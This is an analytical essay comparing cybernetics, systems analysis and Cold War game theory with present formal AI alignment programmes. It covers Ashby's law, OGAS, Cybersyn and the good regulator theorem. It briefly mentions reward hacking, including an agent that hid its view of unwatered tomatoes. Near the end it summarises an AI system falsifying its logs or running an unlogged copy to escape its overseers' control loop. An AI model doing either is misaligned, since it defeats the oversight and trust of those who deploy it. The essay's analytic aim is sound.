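# What cybernetics, systems analysis and Cold War game theory suggest about formal theories of AI alignment

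## What a grand theory of control is, and what it means for one to fail

Cybernetics, systems analysis and game theory are mathematical fields that developed in the 1940s and 1950s, mostly in the United States. Cybernetics is the study of feedback, the process of using the result of one action to correct the next, in animals and machines. Systems analysis compares the costs and effects of alternative plans, at first for weapons and later for government programmes. Game theory is the study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. Each field had successes, but some enthusiasts in each expected the mathematics to work far beyond the problems it had first solved, and the largest of those hopes went unmet.

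Researchers are looking for a formal theory of AI alignment. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Some researchers want a general mathematical account of what an agent is. Others want to prove that a given system will stay within safe limits, or at least to bound the probability that it won't. The lessons they should draw from cybernetics, systems analysis and Cold War game theory depend a good deal on whether those ambitious theories of control disappointed and, if so, how.

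### Control, goals and models

To control something is to choose actions that bring it to a wanted state or keep it there. The goal is that wanted state or, more generally, a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. A formal model is a set of variables with explicit rules for how they change, so anyone can calculate what follows from an action.

Take a thermostat set to 20 degrees Celsius, which switches the heater on when the room cools to 19.5 degrees and off when it warms to 20.5. One equation will do for the room:

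dT/dt = h·u − k·(T − T_out)

The left side is the rate at which the room temperature T changes. T_out is the temperature outside, u is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off, h is the heater's warming rate, and k measures how fast heat leaks out. With h at 11 degrees per hour and k at 0.5 per hour, a heater that never switches off can warm the room to at most h/k, or 22 degrees, above the temperature outside. The goal is a room temperature set on a dial, and the sensor measures that same quantity.

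A budget office has no such dial, because nobody can measure national security the way they measure temperature. In *Financing the Fight* (2021), Robert Hale, the Pentagon's comptroller from 2009 to 2014, describes the usual way round this. Briefings for senior leaders used procurement spending to stand for modernisation, and operations and maintenance spending to stand for readiness. These spending figures are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of the aim itself, and an army can spend more on maintenance without becoming readier to fight.

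A chess player has a clear goal, and the rules provide a complete model of the board. But the player doesn't know the opponent's next move, which the opponent chooses after thinking about the player's plans. A thermostat doesn't face this problem because the room it heats can't reason about it.

A grand theory of control is a formal theory whose proponents claim that one set of concepts can explain or steer many kinds of goal-directed systems, such as thermostats, budget offices and chess players. The British psychiatrist William Ross Ashby, for example, described the subject of cybernetics as "the domain of 'all possible machines'" (quoted in David Auerbach's *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2017). Game theory and systems analysis belonged to a similarly broad project, "Cold War rationality". According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of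 Science, its supporters hoped to apply it to diplomatic negotiations, farm prices and social stability.

A theory's home domain is the set of problems on which it first succeeded and on which people could check it. For the equation above, that is heated rooms. Transfer is applying the theory anywhere else. For example, an economist might keep the equation but read T as employment and the heater as public spending. There is nothing wrong with trying this, but it becomes overreach when somebody claims the transfer has succeeded before testing it, or after it has failed its tests. The residue is the theorems, methods and fields that people keep using after they give up the general claim.

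### Why nobody can simply set an AI system's goal

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers train a network on examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The developers choose the examples, how performance is scored and the training procedure, but the network's behaviour results from an enormous number of small adjustments that no person makes by hand. The finished network has no line of code where somebody could look up its goal and correct it.

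*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects cases of what can go wrong. One agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. This is reward mis-specification, in which the score is a bad proxy for the intended goal. Two other cases are examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that works well enough in training but differs from the intended one elsewhere. An agent trained to open chests with keys also learned the goal of collecting keys. Another, trained to harvest where trees were plentiful, learned to chop as fast as possible and then stripped new environments bare. A better score might have fixed the tomato agent's behaviour. It is less clear that it would have helped with the tree-harvesting agent, whose fast chopping did no harm until trees became scarce.

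In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people who give a machine a purpose had better check that it is "the purpose which we really desire". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) begins its account of alignment with this warning. One present-day method is to write the purpose in prose, as the AI company Anthropic did for its model Claude in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, say the document is 20,000 words long and plays a direct role in training. It is much less exact than a target such as "20 degrees". A formal theory of alignment would need something stricter than prose, namely a specification, which is a formal statement of which behaviour counts as acceptable.

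Much of the mathematics of goals rests on utility and expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number that is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

Suppose an AI assistant can either delete some files that look like duplicates or stop and ask. Deleting them has a 90 per cent chance of being right, with a utility of 10, and a 10 per cent chance of destroying something valuable, with a utility of −60. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−60) = 3. Asking first has a certain utility of 5, so the assistant should ask. If destroying something valuable has a utility of −20 instead, deleting has an expected utility of 9 − 2 = 7, and the assistant should delete. The advice changes at −40. Both calculations are correct, but the advice depends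 on how bad it is to lose the files, and the theory of expected utility does not supply that number.

### Four kinds of failure

A theorem can be false. An engineer might claim that the thermostat above always holds the room within half a degree of 20. But if its sensor lags by twelve minutes and it is 5 degrees outside, the room is still warming by more than 3 degrees an hour as it passes 20.5, and it warms by a further 0.6 degrees before the heater cuts out. This one counterexample disproves the claim, however many rooms the device has kept comfortable.

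The engineer can make the theorem true by adding the assumptions that the sensor and heater react at once, the air outside is colder than the room, and the heater is strong enough to lift the room past 20.5. If the temperature outside then drops to −5 and the heater can raise the room only to 17, the theorem is still true, but the people inside are cold. This failure is harder to catch because rechecking the proof will not reveal it. Somebody has to measure whether the assumptions hold.

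Negative results can mislead in the same way. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that certain simple neural networks cannot perform certain computations. The Open University's *Conclusion* to a course unit on the period calls the mathematics unanswerable and holds that the book stopped most research on neural computing for fifteen years. *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015) attributes this decline to the inference that if simple networks could not perform these computations, complex ones never would. The proof does not cover the many-layered networks in today's AI systems, so it did not justify that pessimism about complex networks.

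An institution can also drop a method for reasons that have little to do with whether it works. In November 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) abandoned one part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on mathematical safety guarantees (ARIA, *Technical Area 2, Phase 2*, 2025). The agency had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. The programme director, David Dalrymple, explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) that the leading general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the needed abilities. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on the safeguards the programme envisaged now looked less likely. No theorem had failed or proved its worth, so the decision is poor evidence for or against the mathematics.

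Older cases are harder to classify. In 1961 the Pentagon adopted a budgeting system built on systems analysis, and in 1966 President Lyndon Johnson ordered every federal agency to use it. Hale writes that this wider experiment failed while the Pentagon kept the system. That outcome alone is compatible with two explanations. The civilian agencies may have given up a method that would have served them, which would be a failure of the institutions. Or the method may have suited weapons but not welfare, which would be a failed transfer and partly a fault in the theory.

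Finally, a movement can dissolve while its tools spread. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook entry *Cybernetics* (1996) calls cybernetics "a science which seems to have dissolved into the others", leaving behind about a dozen useful ideas and pieces of applied mathematics. *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (Erickson, Klein and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar end for Cold War rationality, whose parts "fragmented into academic specialties" once tensions eased and funding ran short (quoted in Weintraub's *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, 2016). This may be a good way for a science to end. It would be much worse for a theory of alignment that someone was relying on to keep a particular AI system safe, because a few useful techniques can't replace a missing guarantee of safety.

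### Whether the three movements failed at all

Historians do not agree on when or why cybernetics ended. Malapi-Nelson says it was dead by 1954, soon after its main series of meetings stopped, while Auerbach, in a review, says it began to fade only towards the end of the 1960s. The usual explanations are lost funding, personal quarrels and the strain of working across so many disciplines. Malapi-Nelson adds unresolved tensions in the movement's idea of what a machine is, and the German research institute ISOE (2005) blames cyberneticians' failure to secure professorships and departments of their own. None of this shows that the ideas were wrong. Auerbach thinks that the success of deep learning has vindicated Wiener's picture of the mind over that of his rivals, and the Australian National University's *Why we need a cybernetic future* (2020) argues for taking the subject up again. In 2021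 Shalizi called his old entry "a little harsh", because in it he had taken for granted that lessons such as the need for a working feedback channel had been absorbed wherever they were useful.

The dispute over the Pentagon's budgeting system is about what standard to judge it by. Hale judges that it produces clearly better budgets than the methods of the 1950s. Acquisition Talk's *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* (2020) argues that such budgeting has worked nowhere, because tracing causes to consequences across all of policy is beyond human capacity. Both could be right, since a system that improves on the methods of the 1950s may still fall far short of what the theory promised. Hale is also not a neutral judge, having run the system for five years. The system's long life is weak evidence that it works. Whitley, Bexfield and colleagues, in *Support for the Planning, Programming,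 Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform Commission*, write that it has been used for more than 60 years, but in "evolving versions", and Hale thinks it survived partly because a later defence secretary let the armed services draw up their own budgets again. The Department of War's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform* page shows that the department is still trying to modernise it.

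Game theory looks least like a failure. A game theorist writing in American Scientist (2007) says that it "totally transformed economic theory", and points to a British auction of radio spectrum, which the reviewer helped design, that raised £22.4 billion. We can't tell from that sum what a plainer auction would have raised, but few people would now call the theory useless to economists. Erickson's *The World the Game Theorists Made* follows the theory from its founding book in 1944 to a revival in economics in the 1980s. Joel Isaac of Christ's College, Cambridge, praises Erickson for showing how it survived a "repeated failure to fulfill the highest hopes of its exponents". A discipline can flourish even if its early champions claimed too much for it, so any verdict of failure has to name the claim that failed.

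### The movements and the current programmes

Present-day work is younger and more varied. Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they reason, developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. In the online essay *We are confused about agency* and the discussion beneath it, participants treat expected utility as the field's current framework and disagree about whether a clean general theory exists for agents with limited computing power. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes one strand of the research, on natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds would arrive at many of the same concepts.

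Other researchers want assurance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee, which depends on a world model that predicts the effects of actions, a specification, and a verifier that produces the proof or the bound on risk. The newest proposal, *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), is more modest than Ashby's "all possible machines". Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua ask when success on the requirements used in training extends to requirements the system has not encountered, and they say that their framework does not fully solve alignment.

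| Movement or programme | Key dates | What its proponents hoped to explain or steer | Dates from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | Founding conferences 1946–1953; Wiener's *Cybernetics* 1948 | Animals, machines and societies | Umpleby (2008), in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* |
| Systems analysis in government | Pentagon 1961; all federal agencies 1966 | Weapons programmes, then public spending | Hale |
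| Cold War game theory | Founding book 1944; revival in economics 1980s | Conflict and bargaining between rational players | Erickson |
| Natural abstraction, within agent foundations | Plans in 2023 and 2025 | The concepts that different minds share | *The Plan − 2025 Update* |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Definition May 2024 | AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee | *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* |
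| Safeguarded AI | Mid-2024 to end of 2027; revised plan May 2026 | Software, hardware and infrastructure with checkable proofs | Ammann |
| Aligned-PAC learning | October 2026 | AI systems facing requirements absent from training | Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua |

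## Feedback: cybernetics as a science of animals, machines and societies

Cybernetics took the idea of feedback from engineering. Negative feedback shrinks the gap between a measured quantity and its target, as a thermostat does. Positive feedback widens the gap, as when a microphone picks up the sound of its own loudspeaker. Negative feedback is useful because a device can correct the gap without information about its cause. A thermostat warms the room whether somebody opened a window or the weather got colder.

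### Why delay matters

Feedback can do harm when the measurement is old. Suppose a factory manager wants to keep the stock in a warehouse at a target level. Let x(t) be the surplus in month t, in tonnes, with a negative number for a shortage. Every month the manager corrects the stock by k times the surplus, but the newest figures are a month old, so

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

Starting from a surplus of 10 tonnes in months 0 and 1, the stock goes as follows:

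| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| k = 1.2 | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 |

With k = 0.5 the stock dips a little below target and settles, but with k = 1.2 the swings grow. In month 2 the warehouse is already 2 tonnes short, but the manager is still responding to month 1's surplus of 10 tonnes and orders another cut of 12 tonnes.

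Substituting x(t) = λ^t into the rule gives λ² − λ + k = 0, whose two roots multiply to k. When k is above 1/4, the roots are complex numbers of equal size, √k, so the swings shrink over time if k is below 1 and grow if k is above 1. With up-to-date figures, the rule would be x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t), which is stable until k reaches 2, and k = 1.2 would quickly bring x close to zero: 10, −2, 0.4, −0.08. The one-month delay alone therefore halves the strength of correction that the manager can safely use.

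### The anti-aircraft predictor

Norbert Wiener ran into a related problem in 1940, when he began working on anti-aircraft guns for the American government. A shell took about 20 seconds to reach a distant bomber, so the gunners had to aim at where the bomber would be by then. *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (Wiener, 1942) reports that when he tuned one of his first designs for a predictor to follow a straight course very accurately, it overshot enormously as soon as the aircraft changed direction. A more stable design predicted less accurately. To find the best compromise, he and the engineer Julian Bigelow needed a numerical measure of error.

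The army wanted hits, but the number of hits is awkward to optimise, so Wiener minimised a proxy, the average squared distance between the plane's predicted and actual positions. He acknowledged the drawback. A shell that bursts 100 yards from a plane is about as useless as one that bursts a mile away, but squaring the distances makes the second miss count about 300 times as much.

From a record of past positions, Wiener calculated autocorrelations, which measure how closely a series of numbers resembles itself a given number of seconds later. These gave him the weight to put on each position in the last ten seconds when predicting 20 seconds ahead. An early version did well in the laboratory, where an operator used a deliberately awkward control to chase a spot of light across a wall. Wiener then tried the method on two real flights that the Army had recorded at Camp Davis in North Carolina.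 Its rival was a simple device by the engineer Hendrik Bode, which drew a straight line from one remembered position through the present one and extended it. Wiener counted any burst within 40 yards as a hit, and in January 1943 he reported these results:

| Method | Hits, flight 303 | Hits, flight 304 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the start of the flight | 6 | 35 |
| Straight line from ten seconds back | 22 | 55 |
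| Straight line with Wiener's statistical correction | 23 | 49 |

The statistical method scored 72 hits in all, and the straight line from ten seconds back scored 77. The statistics came from these same two flights, which should have given the method an advantage. Wiener found it easy to make a version that did slightly better on either flight alone, but not one that did better on both. He wrote that a prediction method "must be transferable to other courses", and estimated that designing one properly would take tens of recorded flights and probably hundreds. He thought the main problem was that an aircraft has 20 seconds to change its path. Two flights are too few to show that the method was bad, but the results gave nobody a reason to build it during the war.

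### From gunnery to the mind

The larger idea survived this result. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison, recounts that the predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, but that the officials who saw it found even this uncanny, because the machine seemed to anticipate what a person meant to do. Wiener had treated the enemy pilot and the aircraft as a single self-correcting machine because he had no access to the pilot. He then treated the gunner on his own side the same way, and began to think that intention might be nothing more than self-correcting movement towards a goal.

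In 1943 Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published a definition of purpose. They called an act purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the acting object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. The next year the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring gave Wiener a list of 14 mental abilities to reproduce with circuits.

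The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition excluded nothing. A clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve seems to meet it, and so does a brick that falls off a building and kills a passer-by. According to Najafi and Galison, Wiener and a colleague replied that a crooked roulette wheel is purposeful but passive, whereas a guided missile is active. Taylor's argument was the stronger one. If a crooked roulette wheel has a purpose, then everything interesting about human purposes must lie in the difference between active and passive systems, which the definition doesn't explain.

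From 1946 to 1953, the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation sponsored conferences in New York on "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems". The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them, and Umpleby lists the mathematician John von Neumann, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, and Ashby among the participants. The meetings took the name cybernetics from Wiener's 1948 book.

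The vocabulary spread quickly after that. Ashby described survival as a kind of stability. In his terms, a mouse survives a cat if the cat's actions leave the mouse in one of the states that count as a living mouse. The British consultant Stafford Beer applied feedback to managing companies. In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), the political scientist Karl Deutsch described governments as steering systems that depend on the flow of messages.

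### The law of requisite variety

Much of this restated old knowledge in new words, but Ashby also proved a theorem. A regulator is the part of a system that selects responses to keep an outcome within bounds. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes regulation as a game played on a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell is the resulting outcome. The disturbance comes first, and the regulator selects a column based on it.

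Now suppose no outcome appears twice in the same column. The law of requisite variety is that if the table has r rows and c columns, the regulator can't reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c.

With 12 disturbances and three responses, for example, at least four outcomes remain. Each outcome appears at most once in each column, so the three responses can produce it for at most three disturbances, and covering all 12 takes at least four outcomes. Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. Twelve disturbances have a variety of about 3.6 bits and three responses about 1.6 bits, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes.

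The condition about columns means that if the regulator always gave the same response, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome. Often that is false. A tortoise's shell, one of Ashby's own examples, responds in the same way to bites and blows, and neither harms the tortoise. Another of his tables has five disturbances and doesn't meet the condition. There the regulator can produce the target outcome every time using two of its responses. If the condition had held, two responses would have left at least three different outcomes.

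Ashby gives a weaker bound for such cases. If each outcome appears m times in a column, the number of outcomes can fall as low as r/(m·c). With 12 disturbances, 3 responses and an m of 4, only one outcome might remain. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of cybernetics, makes the same allowance by subtracting a term for "buffering".

Ashby was right that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it is a theorem about how entries can be arranged in a table. But anyone who applies it to a country has to use observation to determine what the rows, columns and entries are. Ashby nevertheless asked how far a dictator can control a country, and answered that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to exactly one man-power. He added that the future must test this answer, and that its chief virtue for the time being was to be "exact and uncompromising".

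The figure's exactness is of doubtful value because it depends on the assumption that, if Hitler had done nothing, each difference in how Germans behaved would have led to a different outcome. A dictator may be indifferent to most of those differences, in which case the column condition fails and the bound is much weaker.

An exercise in the same chapter has a similar weakness. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can send a total of 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the enemy's ten million, so complete regulation is impossible. The arithmetic is correct, but Ashby made up the million bits, and generals have won battles while knowing very little about what most of the enemy's soldiers were doing.

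The law also sets only a minimum requirement. A government with plenty of possible responses can still choose a bad one, or choose a good one too late. Nor does the law determine what the government should aim at, since Ashby's regulator takes its target as given. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, says that applying the law to institutions and nations is arguably "more art than science", which seems fair.

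### Doubts from two founders

Wiener expected little from cybernetics in the social sciences. Mead and Bateson had urged him to work on social and economic problems. He declined, arguing in his 1948 book that good statistics about a society need long runs of data under nearly constant conditions. Social scientists have short runs under changing conditions, and they may also change people's behavior by studying them.

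Wiener had already set this condition for the gun predictor. A statistical method works only if the statistics of one stretch of data resemble those of the next, and he called whether they do "a question of fact". He had wanted data from up to hundreds of flights to predict an aircraft's path 20 seconds ahead, while an economist studying the effect of a new kind of planning may have only a few decades of data from a single country.

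Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave a similar warning about his own subject. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the engineers' professional group on information theory, asked in its newsletter whether the group should extend its interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon replied the next year in a short article, "The Bandwagon". Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes his view that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments" and was "not necessarily relevant" to psychology, economics and other social sciences. Shannon didn't rule out such applications, but he thought people had to establish them slowly by forming and testing hypotheses, not just by carrying the theory's terms over into a new field.

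### A computer network for the Soviet economy

The Soviet government was more hopeful. Soviet ideologists had at first denounced cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience, but by the 1960s the state was promoting it "beyond all measure", as Najafi and Galison put it. Some Soviet scientists thought it would supply the theory they needed to run a centrally planned economy, and Umpleby reports that the government funded the research generously. This alarmed some American officials, who began to talk of a "cybernetics gap". The American Society for Cybernetics was founded in 1964 largely because of that worry.

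A planned economy looks like a feedback system. Planners set targets, factories report their output, and the planners correct the targets. In practice the reports were slow, and the planners could not keep up with so many products. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, began to design a national computer network to do the work. It became known as OGAS, from the Russian for "all-state automated system".

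Slava Gerovitch's article "InterNyet" (2008) and Benjamin Peters's book *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) describe what became of it. Glushkov planned a main computing centre in Moscow, as many as 200 regional centres, and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Production figures would travel up the network and plans would travel down. But the Central Statistical Administration and the state planning agency both wanted control over economic data, and the finance minister opposed the project. In October 1970 the Politburo declined to back the full network and approved a much weaker programme. During the 1970s ministries and factories installed large numbers of their own computer systems. These were useful locally, but many were incompatible, and nobody ever joined them into the system Glushkov had designed.

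Rival institutions stopped OGAS before anyone could try it, so its fate is poor evidence about whether it would have worked. But Glushkov's scheme needed accurate figures from factory managers, who had reasons to supply inaccurate ones. A manager who revealed that a plant could produce more would get a higher target the next year. A faster network would have delivered the false figures sooner without making them more accurate. Wiener himself had distinguished between studying nature, where the rules are hidden but nobody cheats, and facing an opponent who bluffs, and feedback works much better in the first case.

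### Cybersyn

Chile attempted a smaller project, called Cybersyn, and built much of it. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government was taking over many of the country's largest companies. Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development agency, wrote to Stafford Beer to ask for help managing them. Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) is the standard history of the project.

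Beer's plan had four parts. A network of telex machines, which exchange typed messages over a wire, would connect the nationalised factories with Santiago. A computer program there, Cyberstride, would take in figures such as output, raw materials and absenteeism, flag any unusual ones, and make short-term forecasts. An economic simulator would let officials test policies. They would meet in an operations room with screens on the walls and seven swivel chairs.

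The plan followed Ashby's law. When Cyberstride flagged a problem, the factory's managers would hear first and have a set time to fix it. The warning would go to the level above only if they failed. Ministers would therefore not need a separate response for everything that might go wrong in a factory.

The telex network proved the most useful part. In October 1972 truck owners went on strike, other businesses joined them, and goods stopped moving across much of the country. Officials used the telexes to find out where supplies were short and which roads were open, and to direct the trucks that were still running, which helped the government get through the strike. This success came from fast communication between people who knew what they wanted to ask, and it didn't require Cyberstride's forecasts or any general theory of control.

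The rest remained incomplete. According to Medina's figures, the system included about a quarter of the nationalised enterprises by May 1973, some of them only partly. The engineers finished a prototype of the operations room, but officials never ran the economy from it, and the simulator remained experimental. The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, and the project ended with his government.

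Cybersyn had a better trial than OGAS, but the trial was short and conditions were terrible. Chile had high inflation, a shortage of foreign credit and a bitter political conflict, and a system that monitored production inside factories could do little about any of these. The coup doesn't show whether Beer's methods would have improved the running of Chilean industry in calmer times. The strike tested only the telexes, so the project doesn't prove that cybernetics can steer an economy either.

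### Why the movement faded

Cybernetics spread widely despite having been tested little, and "How to Be Universal" (1993), an article by Geoffrey Bowker, explains much of the reason. Bowker argues that cyberneticians presented their subject as a universal science with a language that every discipline could speak. This allowed what he calls legitimacy exchange. A biologist could cite engineering to support a bold claim about the brain, and an engineer could cite biology to support a bold claim about machines. Both claims gained authority this way, although neither had passed a new test.

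A shared language can still be useful, and some participants had good reasons for wanting one. Mead hoped it would let people from different disciplines do research together, but she said in a 1968 talk, which Umpleby quotes, that "the whole thing fragmented".

Lack of money is one explanation. The leading American centre in the 1960s was Heinz von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. In the early 1970s the Mansfield Amendment stopped the military from paying for research without a military purpose, and the laboratory lost its funding. According to Umpleby, the few university programmes in cybernetics usually closed when their founders retired or died. These events account for much of the timing of the decline in the United States. But money can't be the full explanation, because Soviet cybernetics had plenty of it, along with large institutes, and didn't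 grow into a unified science of control either.

Cybernetics began to face competition from AI in 1956, when people who wanted to understand the brain and people who wanted to write clever programs went separate ways at a conference at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy, who chose the name "artificial intelligence", later said he did so partly to escape association with cybernetics. Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) describes this rivalry and how popular enthusiasm harmed the subject's standing among scientists.

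In *Pickering's Cybernetics*, the historian Andrew Pickering (2025) complains instead that later cyberneticians gave up projects like Grey Walter's robot tortoises and Gordon Pask's interactive artworks for talk about management and conversation. He also says they ignored possible allies in philosophy, the arts and Buddhism. Membership figures give this some support. Umpleby reports that the American Society for Cybernetics usually had fewer than 400 members, and shrank to about 100 after it decided in 1987 to concentrate on "second-order cybernetics", which treats the observer as part of the system. But most scientists had lost interest long before 1987, so Pickering's account explains why the field stayed small better than why it first shrank.

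Another possibility is that the general science had little content. Shalizi argues in his notebook entry *Cybernetics* that control in animals, machines and societies is alike only at a very general level, such as the need for feedback and for a channel that carries information. The details differ, and some forms of control in animals use no feedback. Pickering, who admires cybernetics, comes close to agreeing. He spent years looking for a common essence in the cyberneticians' writings and concluded that there wasn't one, so he made up his own story of what some of them shared.

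Shalizi's other explanation is that other fields absorbed cybernetics, which fits well with the idea that its content was thin. He thinks readers in the 1950s would have hailed *Spikes*, a book about how nerve cells encode information, as a masterwork of biological cybernetics, whereas now it is just good neuroscience. Umpleby's history describes the same pattern on a larger scale, with the work of Turing and von Neumann passing into computer science and Wiener's into electrical engineering.

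A combination of these two explanations seems the most convincing. Specialists took over the parts they could use and test in their own fields, which left too little to sustain a separate science. Lost funding and quarrels then determined when and how cybernetics broke up.

### What remained, and the revival of 2026

Much of this work has lasted. The mathematics behind the gun predictor became the Wiener filter, a standard method for separating a signal from noise. The committee that circulated Wiener's disappointing results had written that the general theory "will doubtless" have other uses. History of Information's *Norbert Weiner Formulates Communication Theory as a Statistical Problem* records that Shannon credited Wiener's 1942 monograph on the method with "the first clear-cut formulation of communication theory as a statistical problem". The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov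 had worked out something very similar a little earlier, so the result didn't depend on the cybernetic movement.

Engineers still use feedback theory everywhere. Ashby's law still holds, and so does the good regulator theorem, which Ashby and Roger Conant proved in 1970 and which relates regulators to models. Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, sees today's research on complex systems as a revival and extension of Wiener's cybernetics, though Umpleby notes that researchers in that field rarely refer to the older work.

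In 2026 several writers proposed reviving cybernetics for AI. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) would base the design of AI agents on it. These agents use a large language model to plan and act over thousands of steps, and engineers have built them mostly by trial and error. The paper matches six cybernetic laws with six design principles.

Some of these are specific enough to test. One common fault is "feedback blindness", in which an agent repeats its old plan and ignores the result a tool just returned. The proposed remedy is to make the agent acknowledge each result before it plans the next step. Another fault is goal drift, in which an agent gradually loses track of its original task as other text accumulates. Wang and colleagues suggest restating the task at intervals and adding a slower process that revises the goal or calls in a human if the drift continues.

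The principle they take from Ashby is much shakier. Wang and colleagues state the law of requisite variety without the condition about columns, and conclude that an agent needs at least as much variety as its environment to complete tasks robustly. A computer has vastly more possible states than any agent can tell apart, so on this principle no agent could work reliably on one. Yet they also celebrate the progress of agents in software engineering and computer use. Agents can manage because most differences between a computer's states don't matter to the task, which is the situation Ashby's condition excludes. Wang and colleagues partly recognise this when they recommend that an agent work within a smaller, "task-relevant" set of possibilities.

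People often warn about losing control of AI without saying what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses cybernetics to define it as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not already certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. Whoever has control must be able to choose and change goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and subsystems whose goals agree well enough with their own.

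This definition usefully separates losing control of an AI system from losing control of the things people care about, such as the food supply. The second could happen through disruption, without any AI taking over. But "requisite variety" here covers physical power, speed of reaction and much else, so it has become a checklist item and no longer gives a bound to calculate. The definition is also very broad. Chin and colleagues conclude that losses of control in their sense have been possible for a long time, so someone worried about a particular AI system would still need to work out what is new about it.

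The 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which shares its title with a book on safety by the engineer Nancy Leveson, examines each step of the control loop. A company that deploys an AI system watches it through logs, so a system that falsified its logs would cut off the company's sensing. A copy of the system running somewhere else would not appear in the logs. A regulator may lack the staff to understand what it sees, or may give in to lobbying. The essay also quotes Leveson, who says that safety standards can take years to change and may fall behind the technology. The warehouse example suggests why such delays matter, although nobody knows the value of k for a government, and an AI industry is not a stock of goods.

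According to the essay, AI is different because a capable system can act on the people and institutions that are supposed to control it. Ashby's law doesn't cover this case, because he proved it for a game in which the regulator sees each disturbance correctly before responding. Overseers reading false logs can't do that, and having more responses to choose from won't help them if they can't tell which one they need.

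## Regulation and models: what the good regulator theorem proves

The law of requisite variety concerns how many responses a regulator needs. In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, asked what information a regulator needs. Their answer was the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

The title became famous. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) counts more than 1,700 citations of the paper, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* lists the title as a law of cybernetics. Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker than what readers often take the title to mean, which is that anything that controls a system well, such as a brain, a government or an AI, must contain a representation of that system.

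### The proof

The theorem concerns a system S, a regulator R and an outcome Z. At an airport, for example, the system includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks, the regulator is the control tower, and the outcomes are all the events that might happen there, good or bad. Each state s of the system has a fixed probability p(s). When the system is in state s, the regulator gives response r with probability p(r|s), and s and r together determine the outcome.

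Conant and Ashby judge the regulator by the entropy of the outcome:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy is zero if the same outcome always happens, and it grows as the outcomes become more numerous and their probabilities more even. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator makes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), smaller.

Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to a state s with r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes with r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Shifting a little probability from the response with the rarer outcome to the other response makes the outcomes less evenly spread, which always lowers the entropy. But an optimal regulator already makes the entropy as low as possible, so the supposition is false. In any state, all the responses that an optimal regulator uses must therefore lead to the same outcome.

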